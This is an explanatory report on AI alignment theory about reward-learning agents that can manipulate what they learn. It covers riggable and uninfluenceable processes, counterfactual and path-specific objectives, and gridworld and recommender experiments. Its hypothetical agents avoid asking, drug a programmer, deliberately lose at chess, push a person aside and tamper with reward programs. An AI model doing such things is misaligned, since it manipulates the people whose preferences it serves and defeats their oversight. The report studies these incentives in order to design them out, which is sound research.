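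If the agent asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly divided between valuing cake and valuing death, and three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. It can predict the answer, but its values change only when it hears the answer. Armstrong notes that if cake had been the easy option, the agent would have schemed to get the answer and accepted a loss to do so.

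Ordinary evidence does not work like this. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's forecast will convince her it is going to rain should be convinced already. More generally, a person's present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each one is. Armstrong asks for the same balance in values. If $C(u)$ is the claim that the utility function $u$ is the correct one, and E stands for the expected value, then for every $u$ and every action $a$

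$$E\big(P(C(u)\mid a)\big)=P(C(u))$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can move from a probability of one half to certainty, as long as it had thought the opposite change equally likely.

Armstrong then shows that the equation is too weak. Suppose the agent will find out before acting which product is easy to make (three units) and which is hard (one unit), with cake and death equally likely to be the easy one. While its values are evenly divided, it plans to make whichever is easy and expects to score 1.5. If a reliable source then told it that the correct value is the hard one, it would make one unit and score 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the equation still holds, because cake and death are treated alike and each keeps a probability of one half. Armstrong therefore proposes requiring the equation to hold given any fact $h$, so that $E(P(C(u)\mid h,a))=P(C(u)\mid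 h)$. He did not know how to build an agent that met this condition and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

He fell back on a cruder design that compensates the agent whenever people replace its utility function. The agent expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change, so it has no motive to steer the replacement. But it would give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

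### Learning processes that only discover facts

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed these ideas into a general theory. Their agent acts and learns its reward function at the same time, over a fixed number of steps. A history $h$ is complete when it runs to the last step. A reward-learning process is any rule that gives a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ once the history is complete. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value

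$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

so each history earns whatever the reward functions learned in that history give it. This is where the incentive to steer comes in, because the policy affects the histories and the histories determine what the agent learns.

The definition of a learning process is deliberately broad and covers rules that nobody would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes a coin left on a rock. An AI may visit the coin in an hour, and it will base its final view on the side it last saw. The AI can turn the coin over during the visit, and its rule for updating is the same whether or not it does, even though the process sounds like a prior followed by an update.

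Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if it does nothing except discover facts about the environment. Suppose there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities $\eta(R\mid\mu)$ to reward functions in each environment $\mu$. The agent cannot observe the environment directly, but it can work out from a history how likely each environment is. A process is uninfluenceable, given the agent's prior, if some $\eta$ satisfies

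$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h)\,\eta(R\mid\mu)$$

for every reward function and every complete history. The agent's actions can change how much it finds out about $\mu$, but $\mu$ alone settles the reward function.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. Reward functions are lists of numbers, so one can average them, and the average is another reward function. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function

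$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy. The condition must also hold part of the way through, starting from any history the agent might have reached by then. If it fails anywhere, the process is riggable.

The proof that an uninfluenceable process is unriggable takes a few lines. Start with the probability that the agent ends up with the reward function $R$ under the policy $\pi$, and substitute the definition of uninfluenceable:

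$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,P(R\mid h)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h)\,\eta(R\mid\mu)$$

By Bayes's rule, $P(h\mid\pi)P(\mu\mid h)$ equals $P(\mu)P(h\mid\mu,\pi)$. (The policy drops out of $P(\mu\mid h)$ because the agent, given what it has seen so far, picks its actions with the same probabilities in every environment, so its own choices are no evidence about which one it is in.) The right-hand side becomes

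$$\sum_\mu P(\mu)\,\eta(R\mid\mu)\sum_h P(h\mid\mu,\pi)=\sum_\mu P(\mu)\,\eta(R\mid\mu)$$

since the probabilities of all the complete histories add up to 1. The policy has disappeared. If every reward function has the same probability under every policy, the expected reward function is the same too. For an agent part of the way through, the argument is identical, with its current probabilities for the environments in place of its prior.

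### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor. The child asks either its mother or its father and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives a reward of 1, whichever parent the child asks. The four environments can be labelled by the mother's answer and then the father's: BB, BD, DB and DD.

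The learning rule never changes in what follows. Only the child's prior over the four environments does.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB or DD, one half each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
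| BD is certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the rule $\eta$ is easy to write down. It assigns $R_B$ to BB and $R_D$ to DD, and asking either parent tells the child which of the two environments it is in. If the environment is certain to be BD, where the parents disagree, the child determines its career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the reply.

The process in the middle row is influenceable, even though the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. Suppose that a suitable $\eta$ exists. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the child is now certain of $R_B$. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so $\eta$ must give $R_B$ probability 1 in BD. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning,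 $\eta$ must give $R_D$ probability 1 in BD. It cannot do both, so no suitable $\eta$ exists. In BD, the child's career depends on whom the child asks, so the environment alone does not determine it.

In this example, the process is unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally likely, and uninfluenceable when neither can happen. A follow-up post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, argues that BD and DB are equally likely only by coincidence, and that new information will probably change this. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and sees that she will say "banker". Only BB and BD remain possible, each with probability one half. Asking the mother is now worth 10 and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the child can rig the result. A designer who expects the system to find diaries or similar evidence has to count the process as riggable from the start, because the definition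 covers every history the agent might reach.

The post also describes a world in which a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, each question gets each answer with the same probability as in the middle row of the table. But this process is uninfluenceable, because the child cannot change the ghost's opinion. Finding the ghost's diary would shift the odds for both parents equally. A designer could not tell from a log of questions and answers which of these worlds the system was in, and would need to know what produces the answers to classify the process.

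### Reversing the reward

In the parent example, the child has no reason to prefer one parent while the odds are equal. An influenceable process can do more damage than it does there, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward function gives 1 when white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

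Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses it, the agent will play one side and be rewarded when the other side wins, and deliberately losing at chess is much easier than winning. Suppose, ignoring draws, that the agent can beat its opponent one time in ten and can always lose. Its expected reward is 0.1 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so it presses the button and loses every game on purpose, although the designer wanted it to play to win.

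The earlier post *uninfluenceable agents* has an example closer to ordinary practice. An agent can wait for a person to confirm which of two reward functions is correct, or it can choose one at random. Either way, each function has a 50% chance of being selected. If the learning process accepts the random choice as the answer, the agent doesn't need to wait for the person. Choosing at random doesn't bias the outcome, so the process passes the test for rigging, but the agent learns nothing about what the person wants. If there were any penalty for waiting, the agent would do better by choosing at random.

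Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), offered a tentative comparison with medical trials. A drug can have no effect on average while helping half the patients and harming the rest. An unriggable process is like one where the agent's actions have no average effect on its reward function, and an uninfluenceable process is like one where they have no effect in any individual case. The comparison fits the chess game well, since the button changes the reward function whichever way the coin lands and the two changes cancel. It also connects the theory to Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015. Given that the coin lands heads, the chance of being rewarded for white's victory is 1 without the button and 0 with it, so the condition rules out this agent.

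### When the two conditions are equivalent

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse in their Theorem 4. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history, though it may have a larger set of environments and a new prior. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

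For the child who thinks all four pairs of answers equally likely, the theorem replaces the two careers with mixtures of them:

| Environment | Reward function in the equivalent process |
|---|---|
| BB | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B-\tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| BD or DB | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B+\tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| DD | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D-\tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the child averages the functions for BB and BD. The doctor terms cancel, leaving $R_B$. If the father says "doctor", the average for BD and DD is $R_D$. The earlier contradiction does not arise because the environments no longer have to contain a pure version of either career. Another solution is to assign $2R_B$ to BB, $2R_D$ to DD and zero to the other two environments.

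These mixtures are implausible descriptions of what anyone wants. In BB, where both parents favour banking, the equivalent process penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. In another version of the example, the parents write down their answers beforehand and the child sees both after choosing whom to ask. The child then knows the environment exactly, so averaging over the original four environments cannot work. Armstrong and colleagues have to add twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice alters what the parents have already written.

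The chess game can be rewritten in the same way, although the paper doesn't do this. In the rewritten version, the reward function is a fixed fact about the environment, either "white wins" or "white does not win", with equal probability. The button changes how the coin lands, and so which side the agent plays. Every history has the same probability and leads to the same reward function as before, but the process is now uninfluenceable. The agent still presses the button, because doing so puts it on the side it wants to lose. The theorem preserves the agent's behaviour even when the designer would hate it. A designer who hears that an unriggable process is "equivalent" to an uninfluenceable one should ask whether the facts in the equivalent version are real facts about the world or were only introduced to make the equivalence work.

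### Paying to rig the result

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and subtract 1 from both reward functions if the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues point out that asking her is then worse under either career:

| | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
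|---|---|---|
| Scored by $R_B$ | 9 | 10 |
| Scored by $R_D$ | 0 | 1 |

The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker reward function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor reward function and a score of 1. Given these scores, the child would keep asking the mother at any penalty below 9. Armstrong and colleagues call this behavior sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the agent chooses one policy even though another is guaranteed to do better under every reward function it might learn.

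They prove that when a learning process is unriggable, no alternative to the best policy does better under every reward function. In outline, an alternative that did better under every reward function would also do better under any average of them. An unriggable process has the same average reward function under both policies, so the alternative would have a higher value than the best policy, which is a contradiction.

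Their Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the reward functions in a way that preserves averages. In the original example without the penalty, the child sacrifices nothing, because neither reward function depends on whom the child asks. Adding the penalty is one such relabelling. So a designer who sees no wasteful behaviour from a riggable system may only have been lucky with the reward values, which can change with new tasks.

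### Where rigid reference and uninfluenceability meet

Armstrong and colleagues do not mention rigid designators, so the comparison here is this report's own. A rigid designator refers to the same thing in every possible world. An uninfluenceable learning process keeps the reward function, or the probability distribution over reward functions, the same within an environment whatever policy the agent follows. The reward function can still differ between environments, and in a useful process it will, because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has to learn something by finding out.

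In the two-dimensional tables for the word "actually", the AI's choice determined the row. For an uninfluenceable process, the rows are environments. Like the character of a word in Kaplan's theory, the rule $\eta$ takes each environment considered as actual and supplies a reward function, which scores every option in that row. The agent doesn't know which row it is in, but its actions can't change the row.

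The two ideas coincide for a goal such as "satisfy the preferences the programmer had at noon on the first day", provided the system starts acting after noon and treats everything it later sees as evidence about those preferences. In each environment the programmer had certain preferences at noon, and $\eta$ assigns the matching reward function. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* notes that the theory in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the same structure, with the user's reward function treated as part of the environment. In that theory, agents that learn the user's intended reward function directly cannot, by definition, tamper with it. Under certain assumptions, their only reason to interfere with the data people provide is to make it more informative.

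Uninfluenceability can be more permissive about time. A goal can pass the test even if it refers to something not yet settled when the system is switched on, such as what a person will want at sixty, as long as nothing the system does could affect it. Most systems that talk to people are unlikely to meet this condition.

### A fixed referent with a steerable learning rule

A designer can write a rigid goal and then undermine it with the learning rule. Suppose the goal refers to what Yudkowsky's programmer wanted at noon, and the system decides what that was by asking him at six and believing his answer. At noon he weakly wanted X. If the system leaves him alone, he says so, and it makes 20 units of X and scores 20. If it drugs him at three so that he says he has always wanted iron, it concludes that he wanted iron at noon, makes 30 units of iron and scores 60. That conclusion is false, because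 the goal still refers to his weak desire for X. But the system maximises the reward function it has learned, whether or not that function is correct.

The fix is to change the learning rule. Suppose the system is 90 per cent sure that he wanted X at noon, and it knows that anyone who takes the drug will ask for iron. His drugged answer is then no evidence of what he wanted, so the system's probability stays at 90 per cent and its best option is to make X, for an expected 0.9 × 20 = 18. If he answers truthfully when sober, asking him sober is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24, because the system can then make whichever product he wanted. The system therefore has no reason to drug him before asking.

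This depends on the system having the right beliefs about the drug. If it thinks the drug makes people truthful and that sober people sometimes lie, it will give him the drug in good faith and believe him when he asks for iron. Under the system's own prior, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because his answer only reveals what he already wanted. Someone who knew what the drug does would see that drugging him always leads to iron, and would call the process riggable. Whether a process meets either definition depends on the prior used, and the designer's prior may differ from the system's.

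Besides a prior over preferences, the system needs a rule that links behaviour to preferences. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* notes that this rule has to cover a lot, including how people are biased and what counts as the person rather than "some brain-surgeried replacement". The system cannot learn this rule from observed behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and biases.

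### Passing the test with the wrong goal

The opposite failure is a goal that passes the test and still rewards manipulation. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. The learning process gives this function a probability of 1 after every history, so the agent can't influence that probability, and the process is unriggable. But the agent still has a major incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concluded that this line of mathematics was probably a dead end unless someone added constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

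The objection reaches further than smiles. The reward function of Yudkowsky's original AI, $u(\theta_T,x)$, rewards rewiring the programmer. But nothing about that function is left to learn, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable. A designer can turn any riggable process into a fixed reward function too. Define

$$R^*(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

and an agent with the fixed reward function $R^*$ will behave exactly like the original. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from this combined function whether the learning process behind it was riggable, and they say their subject is bad learning processes rather than bad behaviour.

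The test can detect a system that gains by changing which reward function it ends up with, so the commenter goes too far in calling it a dead end. But the commenter is right about what it misses, which is a system whose reward function already rewards changing people. The designer has to look for that separately by reading the reward functions. Rigid reference helps with this second task, because a reward function tied to the programmer's original preferences gives no reward for changing them.

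A process can also learn a real fact, but the wrong one. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar. A process that asks a guard at random and accepts the answer is a proper learning process, even though the guard may be lying. The AI learns what that guard says. A process that first works out which guard is truthful, and accepts an answer only when it is sure, sounds better but is open to manipulation. An AI that found death easier to provide could stop investigating just before it became sure, or could take control of the truthful guard. The careless process does better on the test because the test measures only whether the AI can steer the result, so the designer still has to choose the right fact for the AI to learn.

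### Preferences that do not exist yet

For some preferences, there may be no fact to learn when the system starts. An earlier definition, in *uninfluenceable agents*, required the reward function to depend only on the initial state of the world. One commenter objected, on behalf of a pessimist, that people's deepest values don't exist at that time because people construct them through reflection, so a system that looked for them as a historical fact would find the wrong values. Another commenter replied that the values are already implicit in the workings of a person's brain, because otherwise people would have no reason to care where the reflection led.

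The participants distinguished narrow values, such as whether someone is having a nice time, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. The pessimist's case is stronger for ambitious values. Narrow values plausibly exist from the start and can serve as the fixed referent of a goal. But if a person has never thought about the far future, a goal that refers to her present ranking of far futures may refer to nothing definite. The system would have to help her work out a view, and so would help produce what it was supposed to discover.

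Making a learning process uninfluenceable also limits people's ability to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, since the system can influence the people who modify it. To avoid this, developers have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues can make any process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under some default policy, but that policy must also be defined. Many developers would rather keep the ability to correct a system than have a guarantee based on definitions they might have got wrong.

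### Running the test

A designer can run the test on a small model of the system, by hand or with a short program. The steps follow from the definitions, with added checks for the failures above.

1. Write down the possible reward functions, and read each one as if the system were certain of it. If its value rises when people's later preferences, moods or answers change, the reward function itself pays for influence, and the rest of the test will not detect this.

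2. List the environments and their probabilities. Include environments in which people lie, get tired, give in to pressure or change their minds because of something the system did. Include the diaries too, meaning any information the system might find before it asks.

3. Write the learning rule as a probability for each reward function after each complete history. "It learns from feedback" is not specific enough, because the result depends on what the rule does with feedback the system has caused.

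4. Check for rigging by working backwards from the end. At the last step, calculate the expected reward function that follows each available action. If two actions give different answers, the process is riggable. If they all agree, assign the common answer to the history up to that point and repeat the check one step earlier. It is enough to consider policies that do not randomise.

5. Check for influence by looking for $\eta$. If a history makes the system certain of a reward function, then every environment still possible after that history must have that reward function. An environment that needs two different ones, as BD did, proves the process influenceable. Where the system stays uncertain, the conditions on $\eta$ are linear equations with the unknowns confined between 0 and 1, and standard software can say whether a solution exists.

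6. Repeat the calculations with the designer's best estimate of how people really respond, in place of the system's own prior. A process that passes only under the system's prior is safe only if the system is right about people.

A large system has too many histories for this, so a designer can only compare what the system learns under a sample of policies. If the expected reward function differs between them, the process is riggable, but finding no difference shows only that the sampled policies did not rig it. A capable system will search through many more policies than the designer sampled.

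## Tying the goal to what people would have wanted without the system

A designer whose learning process fails this test may still be able to repair it. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that it only discovers facts the system cannot change. The repaired process learns a counterfactual fact, namely what the original process would have concluded if the system had followed some fixed course of action instead of the one it chose.

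### Three envelopes

They introduce the idea with three instructions that a designer might give a new agent. The first is to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent obeys, it cannot influence what it learns, because the reward function has already been written. The second is to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour's time. This process is highly riggable, since the agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. The third is to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own reward function in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

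The counterfactual instruction removes the fragility that came with the phrase "the preferences he will actually have". Under that reading, Yudkowsky's AI scored an option $a$ by $u(\theta_T(a^*),x(a))$, where $a^*$ was whatever the AI was really going to do, so it had to predict its own choice before it could rank its options. The designer can replace $a^*$ with a default $d$:

$$U_d(a)=u(\theta_T(d),\,x(a))$$

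Let $d$ be leaving the programmer alone. If he would then have continued to want X weakly, the options score the same as under "his present preferences", whatever the AI expects to do. If he would have come to crave iron without the AI's influence, making iron scores 60, so the goal changes with his preferences.

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a wider family of designs with a similar purpose, in which the designer alters an agent's rewards to change how it behaves. For instance, the agent may act as if some event, such as a person switching it off or changing its reward function, were certain or impossible.

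### From a default policy to a reward function

Armstrong and colleagues' general construction starts with any learning rule $P(R\mid h)$ and any default policy $\bar\pi$. For each environment $\mu$, it defines

$$\eta_{\bar\pi}(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\bar\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The value $\eta_{\bar\pi}(R\mid\mu)$ is the average probability that the original rule would give $R$ after a complete history, with each history weighted by how likely it is when the default policy runs in $\mu$ from start to finish. This value depends on the environment and the default policy, and the agent can't change either. After a real history $h$, the agent gives each reward function $R$ the probability $\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h)\,\eta_{\bar\pi}(R\mid\mu)$, as in any uninfluenceable process.

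In the example of the child who asks a parent about a career, suppose the default policy is to ask the mother. In the environment BD, where she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", this policy leads to "banker" with certainty, so $\eta_{\bar\pi}$ assigns probability 1 to the banker reward function. The father's answer now counts only as evidence of what the mother would say, which removes the conflict over BD that made the original process influenceable.

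### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting position and the mother two squares east of it. The money is one square north of the start and the stethoscope one square south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

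The standard agent adopts whichever reward function the first parent it asks names. If it asks nobody, it gives each reward function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent uses the construction above. Its default policy is to move east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall, so its correct reward function is the one the mother would name. The paper treats this as the correct answer for both agents, so it reports two figures where the standard agent's own valuation is wrong. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, and the researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times.

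| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent, by its own valuation | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

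When the agent knows that the parents differ, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to the mother, hears the answer it expected, and walks back, taking five turns instead of one. It has to do this because its learning rule assigns the banker reward function only after the mother has spoken. The detour lowers its total reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

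When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent refuses to ask, like the agent that avoided hearing "cake". While it stays uncertain, it values the money at 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the turn. But both parents would have told it to fetch the stethoscope, so by that standard it scores -0.1. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope because it already knows what the mother would say.

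With all four pairs equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Visiting him and then the right object takes three turns, compared with five when visiting the mother first. But half the time the mother would have given the other answer, and the standard agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. The counterfactual agent asks the mother, even though the route is longer.

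If the parents always agree, both agents ask the father. The counterfactual agent asks him to learn what the mother would say. The paper does not calculate how reliable he has to be, but if he agrees with her a fraction $c$ of the time, asking him and following his answer is worth $5.5c-0.3$, while asking her is worth 5.0. The agent therefore does better by walking farther to ask her unless he agrees with her more than about 96 per cent of the time.

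The comparison partly depends on which parent's answer is used for scoring. In the set-up with four equally likely pairs, if the father's answer is used instead, the standard agent earns 5.2 and the counterfactual agent, which still asks the mother, earns 2.25. The set-up where both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the standard agent is wrong whichever parent's answer is used. The experiments used a world with 36 states, and the agents' beliefs about the parents were correct. The results confirm that the construction does what the mathematics predicts, but the experiments don't test whether anyone could apply it to real parents.

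### The default policy decides whose answer counts

The construction guarantees that the agent can't steer what it learns, whatever default the designer picks. A poor default can still make the lesson worthless. For an agent that knows it is in BD, here are three possible defaults on the same grid, two of them added here:

| Default policy | Reward function the agent serves | What it does |
|---|---|---|
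| Visit the mother | Banker | Takes the money |
| Visit the father | Doctor | Takes the stethoscope |
| Walk into a wall without meeting either | Half banker, half doctor | Takes the money |

The last default is the worst, although it looks the most neutral. An agent that never asks would have remained undecided in every environment, so $\eta_{\bar\pi}$ assigns the same half-and-half mixture everywhere. The agent then takes the money even if both parents would tell it to become a doctor. It is uninfluenceable, but it also can't learn its goal from anyone. The goal can sensibly refer to "what people would have wanted if the system had done nothing" only if their wishes would have been recorded without the system's help, as with the envelope.

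Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair that makes a process unriggable, and it treats such a default differently. Suppose the default is to ask nothing and keep a reward function $R$, while asking leads a person to confirm $R$ or to choose $R'$, with equal probability. Asking would shift the expected reward function from $R$ to an even mixture of the two. The repair adds $\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R'$ to the reward function the agent learns from her answer, which brings the average back to $R$. If she chooses $R'$, the agent gets $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$, and if she confirms $R$, it gets $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$. Her answer therefore affects what the agent pursues, whereas the counterfactual construction with the same default would ignore it. But choosing $R'$ produces only a compromise, and confirming $R$ produces an agent that is penalized for doing well by $R'$.

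### Predicting a reward function or inferring a preference

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies the counterfactual idea to an agent whose reward function is a program that a user updates. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the program starts by rewarding rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on squares that reverse the reward for each object. An ordinary reward-maximiser uses these squares to get reward for both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

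In the counterfactual version, the designer chooses a "safe" policy of going to the user and staying there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes updates, it can predict that the program would have ended up rewarding diamonds under this policy, so it collects diamonds. The causal diagram has two copies of most variables, one for what really happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward function from the counterfactual copy scores the real states. As with the parents, the safe policy has to include a visit, because standing still would have left the program rewarding rocks.

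A designer could avoid counterfactuals by having the system treat the person's true utility function as a historical fact, such as what the programmer wanted at noon. The definition of a word in that function, such as "chocolate", would be a historical fact too. But some terms are not yet well defined, and for those the designer can use what the person already wants done about them. If she wanted at noon to decide a term's meaning herself after hearing both sides, that wish is also a historical fact, and the system can act on it.

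*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of approach direct learning. The designer still has to supply the rule that links behaviour to preferences. Designers commonly assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this isn't true of people the system has tampered with.

The counterfactual version doesn't need this assumption, because it predicts the contents of a program, and the system can observe how users change programs. However, the program might be wrong. If the user would have made a mistake in it with the safe policy running, a counterfactual agent acts on that mistake, while a direct learner with a good model of human error could correct for it.

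### Answers from hypothetical people

Other proposals define the goal by the answers a person would give under better conditions. In 2012, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to formalise "indirect normativity", which means specifying values through a procedure for finding them. In his proposal, the utility function is the one a particular person would write down after very long reflection in an idealised setting with enormous computing power. A later proposal by Tamsin Leake, QACI (short for "question-answer counterfactual interval"), starts with a real occasion on which someone received a question and later recorded an answer. The goal depends on what that person would have recorded if the question had been different.

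These goals refer to what a person would have wanted if the AI had stayed off. The person either reflects in a setting the AI never enters or answered before the AI existed, so the AI can't change the answer by influencing anyone alive today. The AI still has to identify the right person and record within its own model of the world, which is a hard problem of reference. It also has to predict the outcome of reflection that never took place.

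*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* classes a related idea, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought better), as a form of "privileged reward". The paper accepts using a single privileged reward function if it leads to good behaviour, but argues that choosing one for a complex setting is hard because someone has to take a moral stance on which idealised person should have the final word. It adds that people may be unable to reach the states of mind they aspire to, in which case nobody could ever confirm the answer.

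### Scoring by how preferences would have drifted

The "natural shifts" objective in the same paper is less ambitious. It asks only how people's preferences would have developed under the inaction policy, the baseline in which the system does nothing. If $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at time $t$ and $R_\theta$ the reward function that goes with a state of mind $\theta$, the system maximises the expected value of

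$$\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy, $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the system's action. Each step gets a score from every state of mind the person might have been in, weighted by how likely that state would have been without the system. This avoids lock-in, since the goal is not confined to the preferences people had at the start. But the paper points out that it gives up on letting the system help people improve on their natural development, and that it can still reward some kinds of influence.

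With Yudkowsky's numbers, the formula can also lead the AI to make iron when the programmer wants X. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a letter will arrive at one o'clock and give the programmer a strong desire for iron, and the AI can't affect this. Making iron is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18, and making X is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. By two o'clock no letter has come. The programmer still wants X, and he would have wanted X without the AI. But the formula as written still gives the letter a weight of 30 per cent, so the AI makes iron.

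The designer needs a counterfactual that keeps the day's facts and changes only what the system did. Armstrong and colleagues' formula can provide one if the designer treats whether the letter arrives as part of the environment, because the agent then learns by two o'clock that it is in an environment where no letter arrives. If the designer models the letter's arrival as chance within a single environment, the formula again averages over both possibilities and the problem returns.

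### Ignoring the path through people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* builds this requirement into its definition. The designer divides the world into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones, such as people's preferences, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. To evaluate an action, the system first calculates what values the delicate variables would have taken under a default action, given the same chance events. It then calculates how much reward the action would produce if the delicate variables had those values.

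The delicate variables keep their default values throughout the calculation, even where they affect the rest of the world. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path scores 1. Taking the short path scores 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and scores 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent plans as though the person will still be on the path whatever it does. Pushing then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

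The path-specific agent still responds to changes it did not seek. The researchers also tried agents that acted at random 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. After such an accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path, since the person is already in the river. The researchers scored the agents on a separate measure, hidden from the agents, that subtracted 11 for each push. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1, or 0.9 when some of its actions were random.

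The paper suggests three ways to estimate the default values:

- simulate how people would change under a trustworthy default policy;
- use a rule of thumb for how they tend to change;
- assume that they stay as they are when the system makes its decision.

It regards the first as the most principled, as long as the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. It also interprets earlier proposals as versions of the same scheme. The counterfactual reward function and Armstrong and colleagues' construction use a default policy, while a frozen model of someone's preferences uses a fixed state.

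The researchers compared the three in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more active. At intervals during training, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. The path-specific versions ranked recommenders by how they would have scored if users' preferences had followed the default. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, and simulating a default policy did slightly better than the other two. The extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time. These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers had written the rules by which their users changed and so could run the counterfactual exactly.

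### Which situation counts as "without the system"

In that experiment, the default policy recommended articles at random, and even this shifted users' preferences somewhat. Random recommendations are also different from having no recommender, and neither may match what would have happened if a company had cancelled its product. Its customers might have gone to a competitor whose system manipulates them more. A goal tied to what they would have wanted "without the system" would then refer to preferences that the competitor had shaped.

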